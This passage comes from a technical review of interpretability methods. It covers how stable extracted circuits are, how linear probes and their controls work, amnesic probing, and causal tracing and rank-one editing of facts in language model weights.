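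The choice can also determine whether an effect appears. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, connections specific to one band helped that band slightly more than the others, by 1.6 to 2.9 percentage points. This advantage was statistically significant with replacement values but not with averages, and it disappeared with zeros. The result with zeros is hard to interpret because zeroing reduced accuracy to near chance in the three largest models, leaving little to measure. Neither replacement values nor zeros are simply better, because replacement values can leave relevant information in place and zeros can put the model in a state that it never enters in normal use.

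The method for scoring components also matters. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) compared two scoring methods on six tasks in five models with two to four billion parameters. For the same task, the two methods' circuits had an overlap of only 0.23 when made of attention heads and whole neuron layers, and 0.16 when made of individual neurons. At the coarser level, circuits that one method found for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56, so the choice of method made more difference than the choice of task.

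In *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025) identify one reason for this instability. A connection's importance varied widely from one input to the next, even when they calculated it exactly. Its average over a sample of inputs is therefore uncertain, and applying a cutoff can turn a small change in that average into a different circuit.

Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, varied seven such choices together, including the scoring method, the ablation, the evaluation metric and the wording of the prompts. Every option came from a published implementation. Because the EU AI Act requires technical documentation for high-risk systems, Mahale wanted to know whether two competent analysts would file the same account. Mahale ran 15,840 combinations on GPT-2 small, using the task with Mary and John, and 7,561 of them produced a circuit.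 A fixed program then turned each circuit into a short statement of which layers matter most and how widely the circuit is spread.

Two randomly chosen combinations produced different statements 73.2% of the time. The most common statement (41%) described a widely spread circuit concentrated in the early layers, and the next most common (28%) described a sparse circuit in the late layers. Fixing the evaluation metric reduced the disagreement to 59.4%, while fixing the ablation reduced it only to 70.1%. Much of the disagreement came from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. Among circuits of equal size, the statements differed 27% of the time, compared with 42% for random circuits. The circuits therefore carry some information about the model, but not enough for two analysts to agree reliably.

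### Whether the different circuits are interchangeable

Mahale's results seem to contradict *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. The median pair of circuits shared only 4% of their connections, and the circuits also behaved differently. Two circuits were both right or both wrong on about 60% of examples, which is almost exactly what their accuracies alone would produce. Their Cohen's kappa was 0.015, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable versions of one mechanism.

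The two studies mostly measure different things. The Pythia researchers kept the method fixed and changed only the words, and their circuits in the four larger models retained at least 80% of the models' accuracy. Mahale changed the method and pooled good circuits with bad ones. A third of the circuits had ten connections, and the smallest were right only about 51% of the time on a choice between two names. Circuits that can't do the task will naturally differ, but that doesn't make them rival explanations of how the model does it.

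Poor circuits can't account for the whole result, since kappa was at most 0.047 at every size, even where accuracy reached 95%. But kappa is a weak test of whether accurate circuits share a mechanism, because it depends heavily on the few examples they get wrong. Two circuits could solve most examples in the same way and still fail on different ones because they lack different connections.

The Pythia circuits might not have scored much better on this measure. In the four larger models, pairs of circuits agreed on 78% to 93% of examples. Their average accuracies ranged from 88% to 96%, so they would have agreed on about 79% to 92% even if their errors had been unrelated. This agreement is little evidence of a shared mechanism, so the case for a shared mechanism depends on the transfer tests, the shared core and the swapped activations.

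The evidence from Pythia suggests that one extraction method, applied repeatedly, finds different versions of the same mechanism. Nobody has shown this for circuits found by different methods. Researchers could test it by taking only Mahale's accurate circuits and checking whether connections found by one method improve the circuits found by another. If a circuit only has to reproduce the behaviour, the ambiguity cannot be removed. A stricter criterion is to keep only the connections that recur across runs, which preserved nearly all of the performance in the larger Pythia models.

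## Probes that read facts from a model's activations

A probe is meant to show only that some information is present in a model's activations, while a circuit should explain how the model arrives at an answer. Probes take little compute to train, even on large models, and often reach high accuracy. But even when a probe is accurate, the model may never use the information, and many different directions in the activations may support an equally good probe.

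### Training a linear probe

Suppose we want to know whether a model's activations distinguish true statements from false ones. We run the model on a thousand statements and save the residual stream at one layer, usually at the last token, where the model has read the whole statement. Each statement gives us a vector h, which we label 1 for true or 0 for false. We then look for a weight vector w and a number b that make

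p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w · h + b))

close to 1 for the true statements and close to 0 for the false ones. The fitting procedure adjusts only w and b, while the language model's own weights stay fixed. Finally, we measure the probe's accuracy on statements that we kept out of the fitting.

The weight vector w has one coordinate for each coordinate of the stream, so it defines a direction. The probe classifies a statement by how far its activation lies along that direction. Some researchers compute the direction without fitting, by subtracting the average activation of one class from that of the other. Others replace the weight vector with a small neural network, or train the probe on the latents of a sparse autoencoder instead of the raw activations.

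### Hidden knowledge in three models

Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, used a linear probe to ask whether models contain more facts than they express. They define knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones. For a given question and a given method of scoring answers,

K = (pairs in which the correct answer scores higher) / (all pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer)

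External scoring methods may use only the probabilities the model assigns to tokens, while internal methods may also use its activations. A model has hidden knowledge if some internal method has a higher average K than every external method, by a statistically significant margin.

The researchers tested three external methods: the probability of generating the answer, the same probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model judges the answer correct when asked. The internal method was a linear probe. One question they asked Gemma 2 9B was which company produces the Volvo B58, a bus. BMW makes an engine that is also called the B58.

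| Answer | Correct | Probability of generating it | Probability of judging it correct | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Volvo Buses | yes | ≈ 0 | 0.980 | 0.465 |
| Volvo | yes | 0.012 | 0.926 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | no | 0.001 | 0.980 | 0.065 |
| BMW engines | no | ≈ 0 | 0.245 | 0.028 |
| BMW | no | 0.761 | 0.941 | 0.024 |
| Stellantis | no | ≈ 0 | ≈ 0 | 0.002 |
| **K** | | 3/8 | 5/8 | 8/8 |

The probe ranks all eight pairs correctly, which counts as perfect knowledge because K measures only the order of the scores. But the probe gives every answer a less than 50% chance of being right, so as a yes-or-no classifier it would have rejected both correct answers.

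The full study evaluated Llama-3-8B, Mistral-7B and Gemma-2-9B on about 1,700 test questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. The researchers chose these relations because the answers are hard to guess and easy to grade. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers from the model and added the correct one if it was missing. Another model graded the answers, and the researchers checked 1,080 of its grades by hand.

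They trained the probe on 2,000 other questions that the model had answered correctly, each with one right and one wrong answer. If they had included questions that the model couldn't answer, the probe might have learned to detect whether the model could answer a question, which doesn't help to rank several answers to the same question.

The probe had a higher average K than all three external methods for every model and every relation. Its average lead over the best of them was 40%, ranging from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. For 9% of the questions, it ranked the correct answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts.

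The practical gain was smaller. Using the probe to choose among the sampled answers raised accuracy from 21.2% to 23.7%. Accuracy would have reached 32.0% if those answers had always included the correct one.

This result doesn't quite meet the study's own definition, which requires the probe to beat every possible external method. Gekhman and colleagues tested three, none of which was trained on labelled examples, whereas the probe was trained on 4,000 labelled answers. A trained combination of the three external scores might close part of the gap. The probe may also have learned which answers are right more often than others. The researchers removed questions that appeared in both the training and test sets, but the same answer, such as a particular record label, could still appear in both.

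The probe also reads the activations after the model has processed the candidate answer, so it tests recognition, which is easier than recall. *On the Tip of the Tongue* (2026) describes a test closer to recall, in which researchers supply only the first token of the correct answer and let the model complete it. As a control, they supply the first tokens of equally probable wrong answers of the same type.

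### Fitting any labels at all

A probe's accuracy on its training data can be worthless as evidence. If we randomly label 500 activations from a stream with 4,096 coordinates, a linear probe can still classify all of them correctly.

To see why, write the activations as the rows of a matrix H, and let y be any list of 500 labels, each 1 or −1. A weight vector w with Hw = y gets every label right. If the points are in general position, no row of H is a combination of the others, so the 500-by-500 matrix HHᵀ has an inverse. We can then choose

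w = Hᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹y

because Hw = HHᵀ(HHᵀ)⁻¹y = y. The argument doesn't depend on what the labels mean, so it holds for all 2⁵⁰⁰ ways of assigning them.

The same thing happens with two activations in two dimensions, such as (2, 1) and (1, 2). The weights (1, −1) give 1 and −1, and the weights (⅓, ⅓) give 1 and 1. Reversing the signs of the weights produces the other two labellings.

With 4,096 coordinates, the solution isn't unique. We can add to w any vector at right angles to all 500 activations without changing the predictions on them, and such vectors fill a space of 3,596 dimensions. The *Inside-Out* probe was in a similar position, with 4,000 training answers and the 4,096 coordinates of Llama's stream, so its evidence comes entirely from the test questions.

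A probe that has fitted labels assigned by coin toss will be right only half the time on new items, so testing on new items reveals the problem. But this test can miss a probe that has memorised something the training and test items share. For example, if we randomly label "the" a verb and keep that label throughout, a probe that recognises the word "the" will give the expected answer in sentences it has never seen.

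### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this problem. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech, using 45 tags. For the control task, they gave each word in the vocabulary a random tag that stayed the same in every sentence. A probe can learn these tags only by memorising them. A probe's selectivity is its accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy of an identical probe on the control task.

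They tested ELMo, a language model that predates the widespread use of transformers. These are the results for its first layer, in per cent:

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2 | 71.2 | 26.0 |
| Neural network with 1,000 hidden units | 97.3 | 92.8 | 4.5 |
| Neural network with 10 hidden units | 97.2 | 80.6 | 16.6 |

All three probes are equally good at the real task, but the large network can memorise almost any set of tags, so its success is weak evidence about ELMo. Selectivity can also change which layer looks better. The linear probe was slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0).

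However, the measure depends on the choice of control. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that random tags produce an unnatural task. A word such as "love" can be a noun or a verb in real text, but the control gives it only one tag, so the best strategy is to memorise each word's tag.

In *Model Internal Sleuthing*, Li and Subramani (2025) probed 25 models for a word's inflection, such as past tense, and for its dictionary form, such as "walk" for "walked". The inflection probes had a selectivity of 0.4 to 0.6. For the dictionary form, linear probes had accuracies of 0.8 to 1.0 in the early layers but a selectivity near zero, which Li and Subramani attribute mostly to surface correlations. But this low selectivity is hard to interpret, because a probe can find the dictionary form by identifying the word and outputting the label it learned for that word,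 which is also how it solves the control task. Selectivity would therefore be low even if the model encoded every word's identity perfectly.

Controls are more informative when researchers design them to test a specific suspicion. In *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026), probes predict whether inserting an activation from a chain of reasoning will correct a model's wrong answer. Activations from early in the chain succeed more often, so a probe could do well just by detecting an activation's position. The researchers therefore trained control probes on labels shuffled among activations from the same position. They measured performance by AUROC, the probability that a probe scores a random positive example above a random negative one. All 50 real probes in the main analysis beat their controls, by an average of 0.284 in Llama 3.1 8B and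 0.263 in Qwen 2.5 7B.

### Measuring description length

In *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, Voita and Titov (2020) proposed measuring how much effort a probe needs to reach its accuracy. In their setup, Alice has the activations and their labels, Bob has only the activations, and Alice wants to send Bob the labels in as few bits as possible.

Alice sends a small first block of labels without any compression, which takes log₂ 45 ≈ 5.5 bits per label when there are 45 tags. Both then train the same probe on those labels. For each label in the next block, Alice needs only −log₂ p bits, where p is the probability that the probe gave to the correct label. If p is ½ she needs one bit, and if p is 0.99 she needs about 0.014. They retrain on everything sent so far and continue until Bob has all the labels. The total is

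t₁ log₂ K − Σ log₂ p(label | activation, earlier blocks)

where t₁ is the size of the first block and K is now the number of tags. If the activations make the labels easy to predict, the probe learns them from few examples and the total is small.

On the same part-of-speech task, a neural-network probe on ELMo's first layer was 97.5% accurate for real tags and 91.9% for random ones, a modest difference, but the real tags took 96,000 bits to send and the random ones 515,000. On the layer below, the probe was more accurate for the random tags (96.3% against 93.7%), but they still took 302,000 bits, compared with 173,000 for the real ones. Description length therefore distinguishes real structure from memorisation in cases where accuracy does not. However, it measures only how easily a probe can extract the information, and the model itself may not use it.

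### Clues in the answer itself

A probe on an answer's correctness can pass a random-label control and still learn nothing about the model's knowledge, because right and wrong answers often look different. For example, in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* (2026), a probe chose among four answers that the model had written to each of 39 questions. It chose a correct answer 34 times, compared with 23 expected by chance. A selector that used only superficial properties, such as the answer's length and whether it hit the token limit, chose a correct answer 35 times.

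The short names in *Inside-Out* offer fewer such clues than long written answers. Even so, *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026) reports that in the standard setting, where models generate the answers, ten features of the answer text match or beat probes on activations. The paper then tests a task without these clues. An ant moves around a grid, and the model sees a proposed final position that is right or wrong. A control confirmed that the position alone doesn't reveal which, scoring exactly 0.5, or chance. On short paths, the model's own output scored 0.59 and a probe scored 0.70. On paths too long for the model to follow, the scores were 0.54 and 0.58. This supports a limited form of hidden knowledge, which appears when the model can partly compute the answer and nearly disappears when it can't.

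Another possibility is that the probe detects which questions are easy. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) tests for this by predicting a model's correctness from its own activations and from those of other models. If another model's activations work equally well, the probe doesn't depend on anything private to the first model. Question difficulty is less of a concern for *Inside-Out*, which only compares answers to the same question.

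A model has hidden knowledge if its activations contain information that its output doesn't reflect. *Bridging the Knowledge-Prediction Gap in LLMs on Multiple-Choice Questions* (2025) found signs of this by training two probes on the same residual stream, one to predict the correct option and one to predict the option the model would choose. The first probe was consistently more accurate than the model's own answers, and the second often predicted the model's choice with more than 90% accuracy. The stream therefore contained evidence of the right answer even when the model was about to answer wrongly. Part of the first probe's advantage could come from correcting a habit of the model, such as favouring one option letter, which requires no extra knowledge of the subject.

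### Removing information and watching behaviour

Most claims about probes concern information that the model supposedly uses, and here accuracy is a poor guide. Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020), in *Amnesic Probing*, tested use by removing the information. For a probe direction w of length 1, they replace each activation with

h′ = h − (w · h)w

so that the probe can no longer distinguish anything along w. They then fit a new probe to what remains, remove its direction too, and repeat until no linear probe does better than always guessing the most common label. If the model's predictions suffer more than they do after removing the same number of random directions, it probably used the information.

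They applied this to the final layer of BERT, an early transformer that predicts words from the text on both sides. The words BERT had to predict were visible in this test, so it normally got 94% of them right.

| Information removed | Probe accuracy before removal | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After removing random directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start of a phrase | 85.1% | 36 | 94.2% | 93.8% |
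| Part of speech (12 classes) | 92.3% | 264 | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Grammatical relation | 76.0% | 738 | 7.1% | 12.3% |

A probe could easily find the start of a phrase, but removing that information did no harm. Removing part of speech did a lot of harm, far more than removing random dimensions. Across six properties, probe accuracy had no clear relationship with the harm caused by removing the property. Elazar and colleagues also conclude that grammatical relations are important, but the evidence for this is weaker because they removed 738 of BERT's 768 dimensions, and removing random ones did nearly as much harm.

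As with any ablation, the result is inconclusive if performance doesn't drop, because other parts of the model may compensate. In BERT, earlier layers may also have finished using the phrase boundaries.

### Deleting a single direction

Many researchers use a shorter version of this test, in which they delete only the original probe's direction. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) shows that this usually leaves the information in place. Jiang trained 60 small four-layer models, using four seeds for each combination of five architectures and three tasks. The tasks were tracking whether the number of ones in a sequence is odd or even, composing permutations, and counting how deeply brackets are nested. After deleting the probe's direction, Jiang trained a new probe on the altered activations. In 58 of the 60 models, the new probe's accuracy was within 0.02 of the original probe's.

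Suppose a layer has two coordinates and stores the same fact y in both, as h = (y, y), and our probe reads the first. Setting that coordinate to zero leaves (0, y). The old probe fails, but a new one can read y from the second coordinate. The effect on the model's behaviour depends on which coordinate its later layers read. If they read the first, the model fails even though the layer still contains y. If they read the second, its behaviour stays the same, and we might wrongly conclude that the model doesn't need y.

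Jiang found both patterns. On the bracket task, deleting one direction reduced a transformer's accuracy by nearly a third, although the new probe worked perfectly. On the other two tasks, it reduced accuracy by at most 4.9%. Jiang then removed directions repeatedly, as Elazar and colleagues had done, and found that the information that had appeared irrelevant on those two tasks was essential. Nine of the ten combinations of task and architecture lost 78% to 98% of their accuracy above chance, while removing equally many random directions reduced it by at most 3.9%.

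Jiang concludes that deleting one direction cannot test whether a model needs the information, however much performance drops. A large drop does show that later layers are sensitive to that particular direction. Deleting random directions with similar variance had almost no effect, so the drop wasn't a side effect of disturbing the layer.

Repeated removal has its own limits. In Pythia-160M and Mamba-130M, two larger models that Jiang fine-tuned, removing 256 of the 768 directions eliminated 71% and 89% of the above-chance accuracy on the odd-or-even task. But the removal brought new probes down to chance in only 4 of 16 cases at this scale. The procedure also removes only what a linear probe can read. In one small model, a new linear probe was at chance after 23 removals, but the model solved the task as well as before, possibly because it stored the information in a nonlinear form.

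### Directions that depend on the prompt

Probe directions also vary with the examples that researchers use to find them. Noël (2026), in *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt*, studied directions meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. Researchers compute these directions by averaging activations on prompts that announce an evaluation, doing the same for prompts that resemble ordinary use, and subtracting one average from the other. Noël wrote six versions of each framing, combined them into 36 pairs, and put the same task text in all of them.

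Two directions computed from the same pair of framings, but from different halves of the tasks, had a cosine similarity of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average similarity of 0.3749. Across four Qwen2.5 models, changing only the wording of the ordinary-use prompts moved the correlation between model size and the probe's score from +0.94 to −0.82, so the wording determined whether larger models appeared more or less aware of being tested.

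The scores may be weak evidence of awareness. The standard test set contrasts multiple-choice questions with real user requests, and a classifier that only counted words separated the two almost perfectly, with an AUROC of 0.993. Directions that Noël built with randomly swapped labels reached 70% to 116% of the published scores.

Averaging over many framings can remove part of this ambiguity. About 27% of the variance in the directions was common to all framings. Noël estimates that ten framings would be enough to compare the OLMo-2 models reliably, but no number would be enough for the Qwen2.5 models with the existing test items. These results come from a method that involves no fitting and was applied to a vague concept, so they may not carry over to probes for facts with clear right answers.

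### Selectivity during training

If decodability and use are different, they may also develop at different times. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) measured the selectivity of linear probes for 12 properties, including part of speech, named-entity type and word frequency, at 19 points in the training of Pythia-410M and Pythia-1B.

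They also introduced Concept Energy, which tracks how sensitive the training objective is to the property at each point in training. The gradient of the loss shows which changes to the activations would most affect the model's predictions at that point. Concept Energy compares how much of this gradient lies in the probe's directions with how much lies in those of a control probe.

Concept Energy's earliest peak came before selectivity rose fastest for 11 of the 12 properties in the smaller model and 9 in the larger. This order depends partly on using the earliest peak. The counts fall to 8 and 7 if the highest peak is used, and to 4 in each model if the measure is the point where half the total has accumulated. Wang and colleagues caution that Concept Energy isn't evidence that the model uses a property.

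Their comparisons with behaviour are more relevant to that question. In Pythia-410M, the probe's selectivity for whether the next verb should be singular or plural rose fastest around step 300, while the model's performance on a grammar test rose fastest around step 1,400. The information seems to have been available well before the model used it reliably. However, a classifier given only the last word before the verb was right 85% of the time, so the early probe may have detected little more than that word.

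Word frequency is an example in the other direction. Pythia-410M's predictions were closest to plain word frequencies at step 256 and then moved away from them, but probes could still read word frequency from the activations long afterwards. High selectivity late in training is therefore compatible with the model relying on the property less than it did earlier.

### What an intervention can settle

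To test whether a model uses the information a probe reads, researchers can copy an activation's component along the probe's direction from one input into another. If the output changes accordingly, later layers respond to the copied component. Barez and colleagues describe this as a test of whether the component is sufficient to produce the behaviour, while removing the component tests whether the behaviour depends on it. Either test can mislead. Jiang cites work by Makelov and colleagues in which such a swap changed the output through a normally dormant pathway, so the experiment seemed to confirm a mechanism that the model doesn't ordinarily use.

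Interventions can also resolve some of the ambiguity among directions. In the layer that stores (y, y), a probe can read the first coordinate, the second, or their average. All three predict y perfectly on every natural input, so more natural data can't distinguish them by accuracy. But if we set the coordinates to (1, 0), a state the model never produces by itself, the three probes give different readings, and the model's output shows which coordinate its later layers use. If they use both, the correct description includes both copies.

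An intervention cannot establish what a direction represents. Suppose all our evaluation prompts are multiple-choice questions and none of our ordinary prompts are. A direction that separates them may represent awareness of being tested or merely the format, and adding it to an activation would change both at once. We can distinguish these interpretations only by using prompts where one is present without the other. For facts, *Inside-Out* partly does this by comparing plausible answers to the same question. The next step would be to copy the component along its probe's direction from "Volvo Buses" to "BMW Group" and see whether the model's judgment of "BMW Group" changes.

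## Attempts to locate single facts in the weights

Probes detect facts in a model's activations, which exist only while the model processes a text. Only the weights persist between texts, so they must contain whatever lets the model complete "The Space Needle is in the city of" with "Seattle". Researchers have mostly looked for the responsible weights in the neuron layers.

### Neuron layers as key-value memories

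*Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (Geva, Schuster and colleagues, 2020) proposed that a neuron layer works like a lookup table, in which a neuron's incoming weights are its key and its outgoing weights are its value. If the stream vector resembles the key, the neuron activates strongly and adds its value to the stream.

"Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories" examined 160 random neurons from a 16-layer model, using the 25 passages that activated each one most. Graduate students found at least one recurring pattern for every neuron. One neuron responded to passages about television shows, and another to text ending in a time range. In the upper layers, the word that a neuron's output weights favoured most matched the next word of its top passage for up to 3.5% of neurons, compared with 0.0004% by chance.

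However, these entries are not individual facts. A typical text activated 10% to 50% of a layer's 4,096 neurons, and in at least 68% of cases the layer's top word differed from every individual neuron's top word. If a layer produces "Seattle", many neurons have usually contributed.

*KnowledgeDebugger* (Benz, Stöpler and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this per-neuron view from a per-layer view, in which the whole list of a layer's neuron activations is one key k, and the layer's second weight matrix W turns that key into a value, Wk. In the per-layer view, many facts can share the same neurons.

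### Causal tracing

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, introduced causal tracing to find where a model recalls a fact. It takes three runs:

1. Run the model on the prompt and save all its activations.
2. Run it again with random noise added to the token vectors of "Space Needle". When Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, did this, the probability of "Seattle" fell from 0.923 to 0.001.
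3. Keep the noise, but copy one saved activation back into its place and let the rest of the computation continue.

The effect of that activation is the probability it recovers:

effect = P(Seattle, with noise and one activation restored) − P(Seattle, with noise)

Meng and colleagues ran this test on 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters, and averaged the results. The noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the stream at the last token of the subject ("Needle" in our example) recovered 8.7 points at layer 15. Restoring only what the neuron layers had added at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. Attention mattered more at the end of the prompt, just before the answer.

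A restored activation might carry only the name "Space Needle", leaving later layers to look up the city. To check, Meng and colleagues froze the neuron layers at that token in their noisy state. Restoring the stream in the lowest layers then no longer helped, while restoring it higher up still did. This suggests that the neuron layers in between turn the name into something closer to the answer. Meng and colleagues hypothesised that these middle layers recall the fact and that attention then copies it to the end of the prompt.

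Later studies have found the same average pattern. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) reports the same two sites in four models, including some that generate text by filling in masked positions, and *Circuit-Diff* (2026) reproduces the tracing results on Gemma-2-2B.

### Changing a fact with a rank-one edit

If a middle layer holds the fact, changing that layer's weights should change the fact. Meng and colleagues tested this by making the model place the Space Needle in Paris. For the key k, they took the neuron activations at "Needle", averaged over 50 random opening texts. For the value v, they searched for a layer output that would make the model answer "Paris" without changing how it continues "Space Needle is a". In simple form, the edit is

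W′ = W + (v − Wk) kᵀ / (kᵀk)

The simplified edit W′ = W + (v − Wk)kᵀ/(kᵀk) makes the matrix return the value v for the key k, since W′k = Wk + (v − Wk) = v. The added term is a column times a row, so it has rank one, which gives the method its name, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME). The full formula replaces kᵀ with (C⁻¹k)ᵀ in both places, where C summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text. Including C reduces the edit's effect on those keys.

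Suppose the Space Needle has the key (1, 0), the Eiffel Tower has (0, 1), and W is the identity matrix. If the first output coordinate stands for Seattle and the second for Paris, both landmarks are in the right city. To move the Space Needle to Paris, we need v = (0, 1), and the formula gives a W′ with rows (0, 0) and (1, 1). The Space Needle now yields (0, 1), and the Eiffel Tower still does. But the output for another Seattle landmark, with the key (0.8, 0.6), changes from (0.8, 0.6) to (0, 1.4), which moves it to Paris too, because its key overlaps with the edited one.

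In practice, the overlap did limited harm. Meng and colleagues inserted 7,500 false facts into GPT-2 XL, one at a time. The new answer became more probable than the old one in every case, and in 96.4% of cases when they rephrased the prompt. For similar subjects that should have kept the old answer, that answer was more probable in 75.4% of cases after editing, down from 78.1% before. Edits around layer 18 generalised best, close to where the average tracing effect peaked, and the researchers took this as confirmation that they had found where the model stores facts.

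The division in ROME's formula can produce an edit that badly damages the model. When Benz and colleagues edited "China is located on the continent of" to end in "Antarctica", the model's perplexity, a measure of how badly it predicts ordinary text, rose fifty-fold. This happens when the subject is a single token at the start of the prompt, and a corrected version of ROME avoids it.

### Tracing did not tell researchers where to edit

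An average over 1,000 facts may not describe any one of them. In 2023, Hase and colleagues compared tracing with editing for each of 652 facts that GPT-J, a six-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. Editing methods usually changed layers 4 to 9, but tracing located many of the facts in other layers, such as 1 to 3 or 16 to 20.

Edits did not work best where tracing found the old fact, although they should have if they work by replacing it. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was −0.13, and at most other layers it was close to zero. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variance in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this only to 94.8%.

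ROME's success rate was above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But this can't account for the whole result, because tracing also explained little when they tried other editing methods and goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Across these conditions, the choice of layer alone explained 58.5% of the variance on average, and tracing never added more than 3.2 percentage points. Tracing added the most when the goal was to make the model answer correctly despite noise on the subject, which closely copies the tracing experiment and has little practical use.

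### Why an edit can work somewhere else

The residual stream is a sum, so an edit can change the model's answer without removing the original fact. Suppose several layers together add 6 to the score of "Seattle". An edit in another layer that adds 10 to the score of "Paris" changes the answer, but the contributions to "Seattle" are still there. Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact and only some happen to do so.

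They found this surprising because swapping a transformer's layers usually damages it badly. Meng and colleagues had cited work that found the opposite. ROME may not need interchangeable layers, because its search for v runs through the actual later layers, so it finds a vector they can use.

An example from Benz and colleagues fits this account. They multiplied GPT-2 XL's residual stream after each layer by the final vocabulary matrix to see which word scored highest. For "Elon Musk was born in", the first sign of South Africa appeared at layer 39, and "South" ranked first from layer 42. After a ROME edit at layer 17 changed the answer to Germany, "Germany" already ranked first at layer 24. If the edit had simply replaced the old fact, we would expect the new answer to emerge at about the same depth as the old one.

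A successful edit to a layer shows that the model can use a fact written there, but it is weak evidence that the old fact was stored in that layer.

### Knowledge neurons, synonyms and symmetry

Dai and colleagues (2022) made a more ambitious claim, that two to five "knowledge neurons" hold a fact. They found these neurons by using gradients to measure how strongly each neuron's activation affected the probability of the answer. *What Does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to Do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) applied the same method to grammar in BERT. The method found one neuron for "this" and "that" and another for "these" and "those", as sharply localised as facts and in the same upper layers. Suppressing the plural neuron also made "scattered" less likely, a word that often comes before plural nouns but doesn't require one. Editing these neurons reversed the model's choice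 of word in at most 5.2% of cases. Niu and colleagues conclude that such neurons hold patterns of word use and that the rest of the model still determines the choice of word.

They also proposed two tests for ROME. The synonym test checks whether an edit carries over to another name for the same thing. After they edited GPT-2 XL to recommend a lawyer for a toothache, it still recommended a dentist for "tooth pain". The symmetry test checks whether an edit carries over when the relation is reversed. After an edit made the model give Rome as the capital of Canada, it still completed "Rome is the capital of" with "Italy".

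The symmetry test is a weaker objection than the synonym test. "Rome is the capital of" doesn't mention Canada, so it never produces the key that the edit changed. Meng and colleagues had already noted that the two directions need separate edits. If the model stores them separately, a precise edit to one should leave the other unchanged. Rome is also still the capital of Italy, so the model's answer isn't wrong. The synonym test shows that the edit depends on how the model represents particular words and may miss the same concept under another name.

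### Locations that change with the wording

Tracing can also give different locations for the same fact. Benz and colleagues traced several phrasings in GPT-2 XL:

| Prompt | Layer found by tracing |
|---|---|
| The Eiffel Tower is in the middle of | 16 |
| You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of | 12 |
| The Eiffel Tower remains the most iconic structure in | 20 |
| The Space Needle is located in downtown | 18 |
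| You can find the Space Needle in downtown | 14 |

These are only a few examples, and they fall in the same broad region. The wording may also change the computation itself. In both Space Needle prompts, "Seattle" was among the top ten words by layer 3, probably because "downtown" suggests it.

Chen, Cao and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Localization*, argue that location in the weights depends on the query, not the fact. For each fact, they found the knowledge neurons for several phrasings and calculated the share of those neurons that appeared for more than one phrasing. In LLaMA3-8B, this share was below their threshold for 77% of facts under all three search methods. Because the methods are variants of one gradient technique, their agreement is not strong evidence.

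Chen, Cao and colleagues then erased the neurons found for one phrasing. For the facts below the threshold, erasure scored 0.34 on that phrasing and 0.04 on the others, where 1 is complete success. Erasing the neurons for all phrasings raised the score on the others to 0.40, but it also raised perplexity by 105%, so general damage may explain some of the improvement. They propose that attention selects different neurons for different queries. That would explain the results, but so would a search method that misses most of the relevant neurons. The score of only 0.34 on the original phrasing makes this second explanation a serious possibility.

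### More precise edits

*Precise Localization of Memories* (Pan, Wang and colleagues, 2025) found that ROME edits spill over to other questions about the same subject. After an edit changed the next Olympic host city to Los Angeles, the model could give "Los Angeles" as the answer to unrelated questions about the Games. This happens partly because ROME's edit acts at the last token of the subject. If the rest of the question comes later, the model hasn't read it yet, so the same key occurs whatever the question is.

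Pan and colleagues instead scored each neuron at the end of the prompt, multiplying its activation by how strongly its outgoing weights promote the answer, and edited only the top neurons. In GPT-J, their edits succeeded about as often as ROME's and scored 84.2% for leaving other relations intact, compared with 37.4% for ROME. But the edits didn't make the model treat the new fact as it would one it had learned, and they scored only 17.5% and 37.4% on two of the three measures of whether the model applies the fact's implications.

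### Removing facts from known locations

All these studies lack an independent record of where the fact is. In *LACUNA*, Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues (2026) created one by planting facts in known weights. They trained models with one and seven billion parameters on invented personal profiles, divided into six groups. Each group was assigned a random 5% of the weights, outside the last two layers and a few other parts, and text about that group could update only those weights. They then applied three methods for removing facts and checked whether each method changed the weights where the facts had been planted.

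The measure was AUROC, here the probability that a weight assigned to the targeted facts has a higher change score than a weight that isn't. For email addresses in the smaller model, SimNPO, the best method not given the right weights, scored 0.515, barely above chance. A method that was given them scored 0.915, but SimNPO suppressed the addresses almost as well. Models treated with the method that was given the weights also leaked the fewest addresses when the researchers retrained them on other personal data and questioned them again, but for numerical data such as phone numbers, SimNPO resisted this attack equally well.

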